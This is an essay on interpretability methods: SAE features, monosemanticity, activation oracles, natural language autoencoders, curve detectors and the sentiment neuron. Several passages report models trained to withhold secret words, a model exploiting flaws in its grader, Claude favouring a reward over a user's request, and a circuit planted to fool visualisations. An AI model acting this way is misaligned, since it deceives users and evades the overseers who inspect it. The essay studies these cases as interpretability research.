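Interventions can show that a network uses a unit's activity, and they can rule out labels that predict the wrong effects. But they can't decide between two labels that differ only in which inputs count as mistakes. Suppose the horse unit has the value 3 on a photograph of a horse and also on one of a cow at night. Patching in the value from either photograph gives the same result, because the later layers receive the same number, so no intervention on that unit can favour "horse" over "horse or cow at night". The choice between the labels depends on the task, as in Harding's test for misrepresentation.

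A failed intervention is ambiguous in another way. When changing one of GPT-2 XL's neurons didn't change the model's output about years, the label may have been wrong, or the model may have stored the year across many neurons. In the second case, "years" could be the right meaning for a direction or a learned feature, and the mistake was looking for it in a single neuron.

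## Comparing candidate units: neurons, directions and learned features

We can identify the right content but assign it to the wrong unit, as may have happened with the label "years". So before we ask what a unit means, we need some reason to think that units of its kind have meanings.

### Three meanings in two neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic. One neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

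The usual explanation is superposition. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes this as a network representing more concepts than a layer has dimensions, which forces the concepts to share neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay for general readers, compares it to a small network simulating a much bigger one.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, n₁ and n₂, and has to record whether a photograph contains a cat, a car or a lamp. It can give each of them a direction, 120 degrees apart:

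- cat: (0.87, 0.5)
- car: (−0.87, 0.5)
- lamp: (0, −1)

If a photograph contains more than one of these objects, the layer adds their directions. To detect a cat, the next layer calculates 0.87n₁ + 0.5n₂ and replaces a negative result with zero. It does the same for the car and the lamp, with separate weights for each.

| Photograph | n₁ | n₂ | Cat reading | Car reading | Lamp reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
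| cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lamp | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second neuron, n₂, has the value 0.5 for both a cat and a car, so n₂ alone doesn't show which is present. Neither response is a mistake, because the next layer combines n₂ with n₁ and separates the two cases. The direction (0.87, 0.5), by contrast, has an obvious meaning.

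Sharing halves the readings when two of the objects appear together and reduces them to zero when all three do. But if each object appears independently in 1% of photographs, two or more appear together in only about three photographs out of 10,000. Superposition works well when few of the things a layer can represent are present at once.

### What sparse autoencoders changed

In this example, each feature of a three-feature sparse autoencoder (SAE) could have one meaning, even though n₂ has none of its own. SAEs trained on real language models have produced many features that are easier to label than neurons, though some of the labels may be wrong.

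Learned features also brought a new problem, because someone has to choose how many features the dictionary contains. One small SAE had a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three features in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64. This is called feature splitting, and it would do little harm if it eventually stopped at a fixed set of features.

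In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Their main experiments used SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

To test completeness, they moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the smaller one's reconstruction error. A drop in error means the added feature carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise means the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". So the smaller SAE missed some features entirely and combined others.

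To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE using the 49,152 directions in the first one's dictionary as data points. This "meta-SAE" had only 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of the parts and five candidate features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out a good deal of what distinguishes one feature from another.

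The training objective helps explain why large dictionaries contain compounds. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination. Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the input is a blue square. The small dictionary uses two features, each with activation 1, so the sparsity penalty ‖z‖₁ is 2. The large dictionary uses one feature, pointing halfway between "blue" and "square", with activation √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the nine compounds even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

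*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) describes how SAEs that reconstruct activations accurately with few features often fail to learn features with one meaning each. A good score on the training objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the features are the right units.

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ, because training starts from random values. Barez and colleagues list the instability of features across random starts among the known failures of SAEs. A feature that appears in only one run might be an accident of that run, or it might be real, if each run finds a different part of a larger set of features. Anyone who claims that a particular feature has a meaning should at least check whether it reappears when the SAE is retrained.

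Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether canonical units exist and whether another method could find them.

### Five criteria for one meaning

It is hard to say whether SAEs succeed without knowing what it is for a unit to be monosemantic, that is, to have one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, finds five criteria in use:

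1. The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
2. It reliably detects a particular concept.
3. A short description in ordinary language captures its behaviour.
4. It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
5. It cannot be split into smaller components.

These criteria can give different answers for the same unit. Suppose the Einstein feature is active on every mention of Einstein and on nothing else. It then passes the first three criteria but fails the fifth, because the meta-SAE splits it into science, Germany and other components.

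A unit could also fail the other way round. Suppose a network repeats some internal step several times and one unit counts the repetitions. That unit has a single causal role and may have no smaller parts. But the inputs that give it the value 3 might have nothing in common that a person would notice, so it would fail the first criterion and probably the second.

According to the paper, a unit is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Other criteria either provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic or describe how easily a person can understand the unit, which is a different property.

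On this view the counter is monosemantic, which seems right. Whether the Einstein feature counts as a single unit depends on what we want to explain. If we want to know when the model will write "Einstein", the parts may add nothing. If we want to know why amplifying the feature also makes the model mention Germany (supposing it does), the parts help, and the feature no longer counts as a single unit.

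The first condition requires a unit to correspond to one causally relevant variable. To say that it does, we need an account of which variables the computation has, and several accounts can fit the same small network. The claim that a unit has one meaning therefore presupposes a semantic account of at least the part of the network around it.

### Are the most active features the clearest?

Zhang and Wang judge the dictionary as a whole. They want its features to be "atomic interpretable units" that match concepts one to one, with every concept covered, every feature used, and only a few features active at once.

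Most evaluations weight all features equally, but a few features account for a disproportionate share of the activity. In the typical SAE that Zhang and Wang studied, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. They therefore ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation, and compared the top quarter with the rest.

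To score a feature, they had a language model use the feature's automatically written label to rank three new inputs, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's range. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

Across more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 features, the order was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the others. This small gap depends on the type of SAE. For BatchTopK SAEs, accuracy rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant, while two other types showed no significant difference. Higher accuracy on the most dominant features would be more useful, since an explanation of the network is most likely to mention them. However, dominance measures activation, and a feature with a large activation does not necessarily have a large effect on the output.

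Dominant features were also more likely to be near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their dictionary directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant counterparts as the average active feature.

Some of these pairs are active on different inputs, a pattern that Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for a small Pythia model, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only seven times together. Zhang and Wang then added each feature's direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither was active. Both usually made the model more likely to write "aim", and their effects on its output were almost identical (a cosine similarity of 0.94).

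Labelling these two features by the inputs that activate them would give two meanings, but labelling them by their effects would give one. The network may well use a single variable that the SAE has split between two features. If so, each feature could have an accurate input-based description and still be only part of the unit that carries the meaning.

### Units that the network can keep apart

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons and learned features on two measures. Fidelity measures how well the units reconstruct the layer's activations, with 1 being a perfect score. Stability measures how distinguishable different combinations of units remain. Despite its name, it does not measure whether a second training run finds the same units.

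The stability measure builds on a result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. If at most K units are active at once, and μ is the largest overlap between any two of their directions, then no two combinations can produce the same activations as long as

μ < 1/(2K − 1).

In the example with the cat, the car and the lamp, any two directions overlap by 0.5 (ignoring the sign). If only one object can be present, the limit is 1 and the condition holds, but if two can be present, the limit falls to 1/3 and the condition fails. In that case, "a cat and a car" gives the activations (0, 1), the same as "minus one lamp".

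Hu, Cao and colleagues adapt the definition of overlap to each network, because rewriting a network's weights can change ordinary angles without changing what the network computes. Their stability score is roughly the share of cases where the condition holds.

Neurons had high fidelity and low stability in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Features from published SAEs were more stable but less faithful. For example, a large published SAE for the bigger Gemma model had a fidelity of 0.71 and a stability of 0.89 on Wikipedia text. A new kind of SAE, whose features can be strongly positive or negative and are otherwise zero, had a fidelity of 0.97 and a stability above 0.99. The comparison favours the new SAEs somewhat, because the published ones had learned from more general text. But in all eight combinations of model and data, the new type also beat four other designs that Hu, Cao and colleagues trained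 themselves.

More stable dictionaries tended to have features that people rated as more monosemantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of data, model and SAE type. This supports the idea that a unit needs to be distinguishable from its neighbours before it can have one meaning.

The units need not match human concepts. Hu, Cao and colleagues compared them with HowNet, a database in which experts broke word meanings into basic components called sememes. Only about 1% of sememes corresponded closely to a single unit, and most needed more than six units, often from different layers. A label for an ordinary concept will therefore usually fit a group of units better than any single unit.

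High scores on both measures also don't determine which dictionary to use. In the example with colours and shapes, the six simple features and the nine compounds both reconstruct the activations perfectly. The six are perpendicular, so their overlap is zero. The nine overlap, but only one is active at a time, which is within the limit of 1, so they pass too. To choose between them, we need to know how the network uses the activations next. If changing "blue" to "red" has the same effect whatever the shape, colour is a variable in its own right, and the six features are the better units.

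### The strong feature hypothesis

Large dictionaries appeal to people partly because they hope a complete list of labeled features would explain a whole network. Some people also hope to make AI systems safer by checking such a list for dangerous features. Both hopes depend on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis, that everything a network computes with is a direction in activation space and that a person can understand each direction by itself. There is plenty of evidence for the weak version, that networks represent some things as directions.

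Critics doubt that the world divides into simple concepts for the directions to stand for. "Dog" could be one concept or a compound of breeds, and a bigger dictionary can always split it further. At the extreme, an SAE could have one feature for every training input, which would give perfect reconstruction without explaining anything. Some variables, like the counter above, also make sense only to someone who already understands the procedure they belong to.

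Some evidence suggests that a single direction can also be too small a unit. Leask and colleagues cite work on a cluster of GPT-2 features whose combined activity arranges the names of the weekdays in a circle. "Wednesday" then corresponds to a position in a plane, and each direction in that plane gives only part of that position.

A deeper objection is that a system can know something without having any internal state that stands for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such representation tacit, as opposed to explicit. A person deciding how a knight may move could look up a stored rule, but some process must eventually apply rules without looking up another, or every rule would need a further rule for using it. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as though it had the goal of reproducing because its many separate behaviours together lead it to reproduce, but nothing inside it stands for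 the goal. If an AI system had a goal in the same way, a complete list of its features could leave the goal out.

The game-playing system AlphaZero, a popular example, may choose one chess move over another because a search through thousands of positions ranked it higher, without storing the reason anywhere. That search is an ordinary program that runs outside AlphaZero's neural network, which weakens the example, but nothing rules out a network whose own layers work in a similar way.

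One could defend the hypothesis by dropping the requirement that people can understand each direction. That version is hard to test, because tacit knowledge and an incomprehensible feature both appear to a researcher as behaviour that the existing labels don't explain.

I think a better reply accepts that tacit knowledge exists and asks what it counts against.

It counts against a list of labelled states, but a semantic account can also give meanings to operations, such as the one labelled "average rainfall" in Tull and colleagues' example. Such an account could also label a group of connections "applies the rule for knights" without finding a unit that stores the rule. A claim about what one unit means is even safer, because it requires only the weak version of the hypothesis.

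### Putting a whole activation into words

Since late 2025, several groups have avoided the choice of unit by training language models to describe a layer's entire activation vector. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle receives a prompt such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" together with a placeholder for each activation vector v. At each placeholder, the experimenter changes the oracle's own early activation h to

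h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

which adds v's direction at a size that suits the oracle. The training data consisted of about a million examples with known answers. Some asked about the instructions the model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that had learned to withhold information. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a word without writing it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracle's training data included no activations from models that withheld information.

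An oracle needs a question, and the question may suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, uses two language models. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor R turns the paragraphs back into an activation. After some initial practice on summaries of texts, training reduces the average of

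‖h − R(V(h))‖².

This resembles an SAE with English text in place of the list of features. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations of several Claude models. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme.

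These descriptions are about the state of a whole layer at one point in one text. They don't assign a lasting meaning to any unit or show which part of the vector a given phrase comes from.

### Do the words report what the vector contains?

Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Tuesday" whenever an activation carried information about cats, and the reconstructor learned to turn "Tuesday" back into a cat activation. Reconstruction would be perfect even though every description was false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

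There is some evidence of such a gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so little of the information depends on exact wording. But this test would not detect the "Tuesday" code, because the reconstructor could learn to treat "mardi" the same way.

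Checking individual claims is more direct. The descriptions often made false claims about the text, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several positions. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

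Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased in other models under the standard method, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen curbed this increase by instead training the verbaliser to describe the range of activations compatible with a text.

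*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then infer the answer from that text, so its answer can be correct even if the original model never computed it. Asking about secrets that the text doesn't reveal, such as the hidden words, partly addresses this problem.

A description may also draw on information already stored in the verbaliser's weights. In one of Anthropic's tests, descriptions revealed that a model had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of that model, so its weights may already have held information about the flaws. Giving it activations from a model without this training would help show whether the information came from the activations or from the verbaliser itself.

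*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks claims against the vector itself. It uses stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the true content is known exactly. It then trains new linear probes to test whether the activations encode what a description claims. A successful probe shows only that the information is encoded, which is all the paper's definition of a faithful claim requires.

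To find out whether Claude uses the information, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, adjusted related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations. In only about half of the attempts, Claude rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

A second experiment is more convincing because the edit didn't contain the answer. Claude's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, which made odd answers much more common than steering with a random vector did. However, the original behaviour didn't reappear when they tried the public version of the model. The edit also tests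 only the claim about reward, so the rest of the description could still be false.

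## Test cases: networks with known meanings and neurons studied in depth

A description of Claude's activations is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what they contain. Researchers can instead build a network to a known design and see whether an interpretability method recovers that design. They can also study a few neurons in an ordinary trained network until they have ruled out most rival labels.

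### A program compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs written in a language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. Steps that change the value at each position separately become feed-forward layers, and steps that average a value over selected positions become attention heads. Each variable gets dimensions of the residual stream that no other variable uses.

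Their main example calculates, at every position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

1. Set is_x to 1 wherever the letter is "x", and to 0 elsewhere.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Set frac_prevs to the average of is_x over the selected positions.

The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including one called tokens:x that marks each "x". A feed-forward layer writes is_x to one of the other two, and the attention layer after it writes frac_prevs to the other. The table shows the values of is_x and frac_prevs for the string "xacx". The last row shows the output if an experimenter sets is_x to 1 at the letter "a".

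| | first x | a | c | second x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokens:x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| frac_prevs after the change | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The first two rows are identical, so a method that labels units by their activations would give both the label "the current letter is x", which is true of both. But once the network has calculated is_x, no later step reads tokens:x, so changing it from then on has no effect on the output. Because we know which of these two dimensions is still used, we can test whether a method distinguishes encoded information from used information.

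Lindner and colleagues also tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a learned linear map. The counting program still worked with six dimensions. A sorting program stayed nearly perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched the original's (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8). The original network has a separate dimension for each place in the sorted order, and it switches on the one for the place where a number should go. The compressed network seems to record the place as an amount along a single dimension. In Tull and colleagues' terms, the abstract interpretation still held but the concrete one didn't, so the compiler's labels were no longer reliable for checking interpretations of the network.

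### Training a network to follow a known algorithm

Even a compressed network of this kind differs greatly from a trained one. Most of a compiled network's weights are zero, and nothing is in superposition. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 86 small transformers trained from scratch to follow known algorithms. Of these, 85 follow RASP programs and one follows a simplified account of how GPT-2 does indirect object identification.

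They first assign each step of the algorithm to particular attention heads or feed-forward layers. During training, they carry out the same interchange interventions on the network and on the algorithm, and penalise any difference in the results. An earlier version of this method stopped there, so a network could pass even if parts that were supposed to do nothing affected its output. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2, and the network adds up three parts with the values 3x + 2, x and −x. Copying the first part from another input gives the predicted output, because the other two cancel. But copying only the second part also changes the output, although according to the answer key it should have no effect.

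Gupta and colleagues close the loophole by also copying values into the unassigned parts and penalising any change in the output. They train each network until it passes every test of both kinds on the validation data. Even so, which parts belong to the circuit depends somewhat on the kind of intervention. With mean ablation, only the assigned parts affect the output, but with zero ablation some unassigned parts do too. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers distrust zero ablation.

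They used 16 of the networks to compare five methods of finding circuits automatically. Each method ranks the connections between components by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing would give 0.5.

ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. If we picked one score at random for each method, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which mostly used circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of interventions from gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

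The scores measure how well methods rank connections, but a method could rank them well and still never return exactly the right circuit. The scores also apply to whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can find the parts that a semantic account has to cover, not whether it can identify what a single neuron means. To test that, Gupta and colleagues point to FIND, a benchmark in which a tool has to describe an unknown function by choosing inputs and observing the outputs.

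### How far the results carry over

Built networks may differ from trained ones in important ways. InterpBench's networks have weights distributed much like those of ordinary transformers, but each runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their tests because their networks have too few features for the results to be informative.

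Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks "a minimum bar". A method might succeed on them only because every variable has its own dimension. Gupta and colleagues go further, arguing that methods that fail on their small networks won't give faithful results on large ones.

I doubt that this is always true, partly because they found very small gradients in their own networks. The small gradients, perhaps caused by the unusually strict training, may be why two of the gradient methods did badly. Those methods might do better on a network not trained this way.

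The builders also don't know whether accounts other than their own are true of the network. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of consistent accounts of some tiny networks, so a method could return a different account that passes every intervention and still get a lower score. This is less of a problem when testing whether a method finds the components that matter, since Gupta and colleagues trained the unassigned components not to matter. It would be a serious problem for a benchmark of what each component represents.

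### A curve detector's responses

The alternative is to study a network that nobody designed, and to choose a unit whose supposed meaning is easy to test. Curves suit this well because anyone can draw the ones a test needs. The image classifier InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) was trained only to sort photographs into categories such as breeds of dog, but ten neurons in its layer 3b seem to detect curves. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying these neurons, concentrating on one called 3b:379.

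*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) breaks "this neuron detects curves" into three claims: the neuron responds to curves themselves, not to something that tends to accompany them; it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; and it has no other meaningful function. A fourth claim concerns the group, that the ten neurons together cover every orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven lines of evidence that such neurons detect curves, and the first three require only the neuron and its inputs.

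The first test used images synthesised to activate these neurons. The images always contained curves, even when the optimiser was also rewarded for producing varied images. Everything in these images is there because it raised the activation, so this shows that curves cause the neurons to activate.

Synthesised images show much less about what a neuron does with ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), researchers added a circuit to InceptionV1 that responded differently to synthesised and natural images. This let them make the synthesised images for the whole last layer show almost anything, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody had tampered with the curve detectors in this way, but the experiment shows why synthesised images alone can't establish how a neuron responds to photographs.

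The second line of evidence comes from photographs. Neuron 3b:379 is active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves at the neuron's preferred orientation, while weaker ones tended to come from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation inhibited the neuron.

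The weak activations are less clear-cut, and they are so much more common than strong ones that most images classed as curves barely activate the neuron or don't activate it at all. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors, so they don't report precision and recall. Instead, they weight each image by its activation, so that one image with an activation of 500 counts as much as a hundred with an activation of 5. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's activity.

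To find the source of the remaining 45%, Cammarata and colleagues looked at which neurons in the previous layer had contributed to the activation, and drew what those neurons respond to. The drawings often showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and the team suggests that the neuron may detect curves better than a person does. This may be right, but the previous layer contains simpler curve detectors, so the drawings would tend to show curves even if the neuron had activated where there was no curve.

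The third line of evidence comes from drawn curves, which avoid the problem of labelling because the experimenter knows exactly what is in the image. Some simple drawings raised the activation of 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Because the drawings contain no clocks, they also answer the worry that the neuron was detecting clocks, which appeared in many of the photographs. Changing the colour of the curve or filling it in made little difference.

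Cammarata and colleagues used angles to test whether the neuron responds to any shape with an edge in the right direction. An angle activated the neuron when one side lined up with part of the preferred curve, and the response was strongest when the whole angle most resembled that curve. Rounding the corner strengthened the response further. Straight lines in a narrow range of orientations also had some effect, as expected if the neuron tolerates curves of very large radius.

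The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so "active when there is a curve at this orientation" is true only as a rule with exceptions. The label is still much better tested than most, because researchers tested each obvious alternative (clocks, edges, corners) with an experiment that could have supported it.

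### What the neighbouring neurons add

The other four lines of evidence involve more than one neuron. When Cammarata and colleagues rotated a photograph that activated one curve detector, that detector's activity gradually fell and the activity of the detector for the next orientation rose. This supports the label for each neuron, because if a neuron responded to clocks, we wouldn't expect its activity to fall and its neighbour's to rise when the clock turned. This evidence doesn't depend on having labelled the neighbours first.

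The neurons in 3b, however, cover some orientations poorly, and neurons that respond to two different orientations only partly fill the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders learned features that detect curves at orientations the neurons had left uncovered. The claim about single neurons still holds, but the claim that the whole family covers every orientation fits learned features better than neurons.

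The fifth line of evidence is the weights that feed into a curve detector. Each connection from a neuron in the previous layer is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When the earlier neuron is a simpler curve detector with the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights near zero or below. The later neuron therefore responds to small pieces of curve arranged along a larger one. Connections from simpler detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places.

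The weights are a different sort of evidence, because they explain why the neuron responds to curves and make a second, unrelated function less likely. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of such a function in the weights, though they admit they don't understand many of the small ones. But we can't interpret the weights until we know what the earlier neuron responds to. If "simple curve detector" were the wrong label for that neuron, the reading of the weights would be wrong too.

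The argument isn't circular, because the first layer's weights apply directly to pixels and anyone can look at them without labelling another neuron. Researchers can then work upwards through edges, lines and simple curves. The result, though, is a small semantic account covering several layers.

The sixth line of evidence is downstream use. Neurons in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors, with weights arranged as one would expect. This evidence also relies on labels for other neurons, and it concerns connections, not measured effects. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) reports a measured effect for a different unit. Removing a detector for right-facing animal heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

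One neuron in that next layer shows how context can change a label. Its responses to drawn curves suggest that it detects upward-facing curves, but it also responds, puzzlingly, to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so "tilted circle" explains all its responses better than "curve" does. Cammarata and colleagues treat the choice of label as partly a matter of judgement.

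The last line of evidence is a hand-built replacement for the natural curve detectors. Olah wrote a short program that set the weights of a new network using only the understanding gained from the original. The new network has hundreds of neurons in five layers, with around 50,000 weights, and ends in a set of artificial curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared these with the natural detectors on drawn curves and found similar activations across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial neurons work less well with colour and texture.

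This is the strongest of the seven for a semantic account, because a person can't set the weights from line detectors to curve detectors without saying what every neuron on the way is for. Its support for the label on 3b:379 is more indirect. It shows that the proposed algorithm would produce a neuron that behaves much the same way on drawings, but another algorithm might too. Matching activations on drawings also doesn't show that the rest of InceptionV1 would work as well with the artificial neurons in place.

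Lindner and colleagues describe how Neel Nanda and others worked out how a small transformer did modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), then replaced some of the components in the network with their own idealised versions. The network's performance improved, which is hard to explain unless their account of those components was roughly right.

Similar detectors appear in several other image classifiers, and even in a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces the transformer's detector for the upper half of a curve back to simpler curve detectors and, before them, to line detectors. Detecting curves seems to be a useful step in recognising objects, which is some reason to prefer the label "curve" to an odder one that fits one network's responses equally well.

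All this work covered ten neurons, and Cammarata and colleagues had expected it to take a week. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, but they hadn't studied most of those in nearly as much detail.

### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues described a language model trained only to predict how text continued in a huge collection of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons, which became known as the sentiment neuron, was a very good guide to whether a review was positive or negative.

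Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) re-examined the sentiment neuron in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish positive from negative reviews using the language model's activations at the end of each text. Some classifiers used every neuron, some used every neuron except the sentiment neuron, and some used only the sentiment neuron. The table gives their accuracy, in per cent, on four collections of reviews.

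| Reviews | All neurons | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.8 | 91.9 | 88.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.5 | 87.0 | 84.5 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.4 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
| IMDB | 92.3 | 91.8 | 91.5 |

The last column explains the excitement, since this neuron's value alone is enough to classify about nine reviews in ten correctly. But the middle column shows that a classifier that uses the other neurons is almost as accurate without this one. Donnelly and Roegiest also found other neurons that were nearly as accurate on their own. When they trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen neurons each, most did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

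These results refute the idea that the model stores all or most of what it has learned about sentiment in one place, but not the narrower claim that the neuron signifies sentiment. A hundred neurons that each carry a little information can easily outperform one that carries a lot, and overlap among the curve detectors doesn't make their labels false either. The phrase "the sentiment neuron" is misleading because "the" suggests that there is only one.

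Donnelly and Roegiest also deleted the neuron for a different purpose from that of the usual ablation. They removed it from the data for a new classifier, which then learned to do without it. This helps show where information about sentiment is encoded, but not whether the language model uses the neuron when it writes. Radford and colleagues had some evidence that it does, because fixing the neuron's value while the model generated reviews made the reviews positive or negative.

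A further experiment raises doubts about what the activations carry. Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test review. On the Stanford reviews, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons fell from 91.8% to 52.2%, close to guessing. Adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.2%. One extra word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten copies of "Wonderful" lowered accuracy to 50.3%. Averaging the activations over the whole review, instead of using only the final ones, made the classifier far more robust.

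So the final activations seem to follow the tone of the most recent words more than the review's overall verdict. The two usually agree in ordinary reviews, which is why high accuracy couldn't distinguish them. The experiment used every neuron, so it doesn't show how much the sentiment neuron itself contributes to this effect. Still, "the text has just been positive" is an obvious alternative to "this review is positive" as a label for that neuron. Reviews that change tone near the end could be used to test both labels on that neuron alone.

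Later evidence suggests that a neuron may have been the wrong unit to study. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that each of several language models has a single direction that mostly captures sentiment across a range of tasks, with positive at one end and negative at the other. They confirmed by intervention that this direction affects the models' behavior. Such a direction could include much of the information that Donnelly and Roegiest found outside the sentiment neuron.
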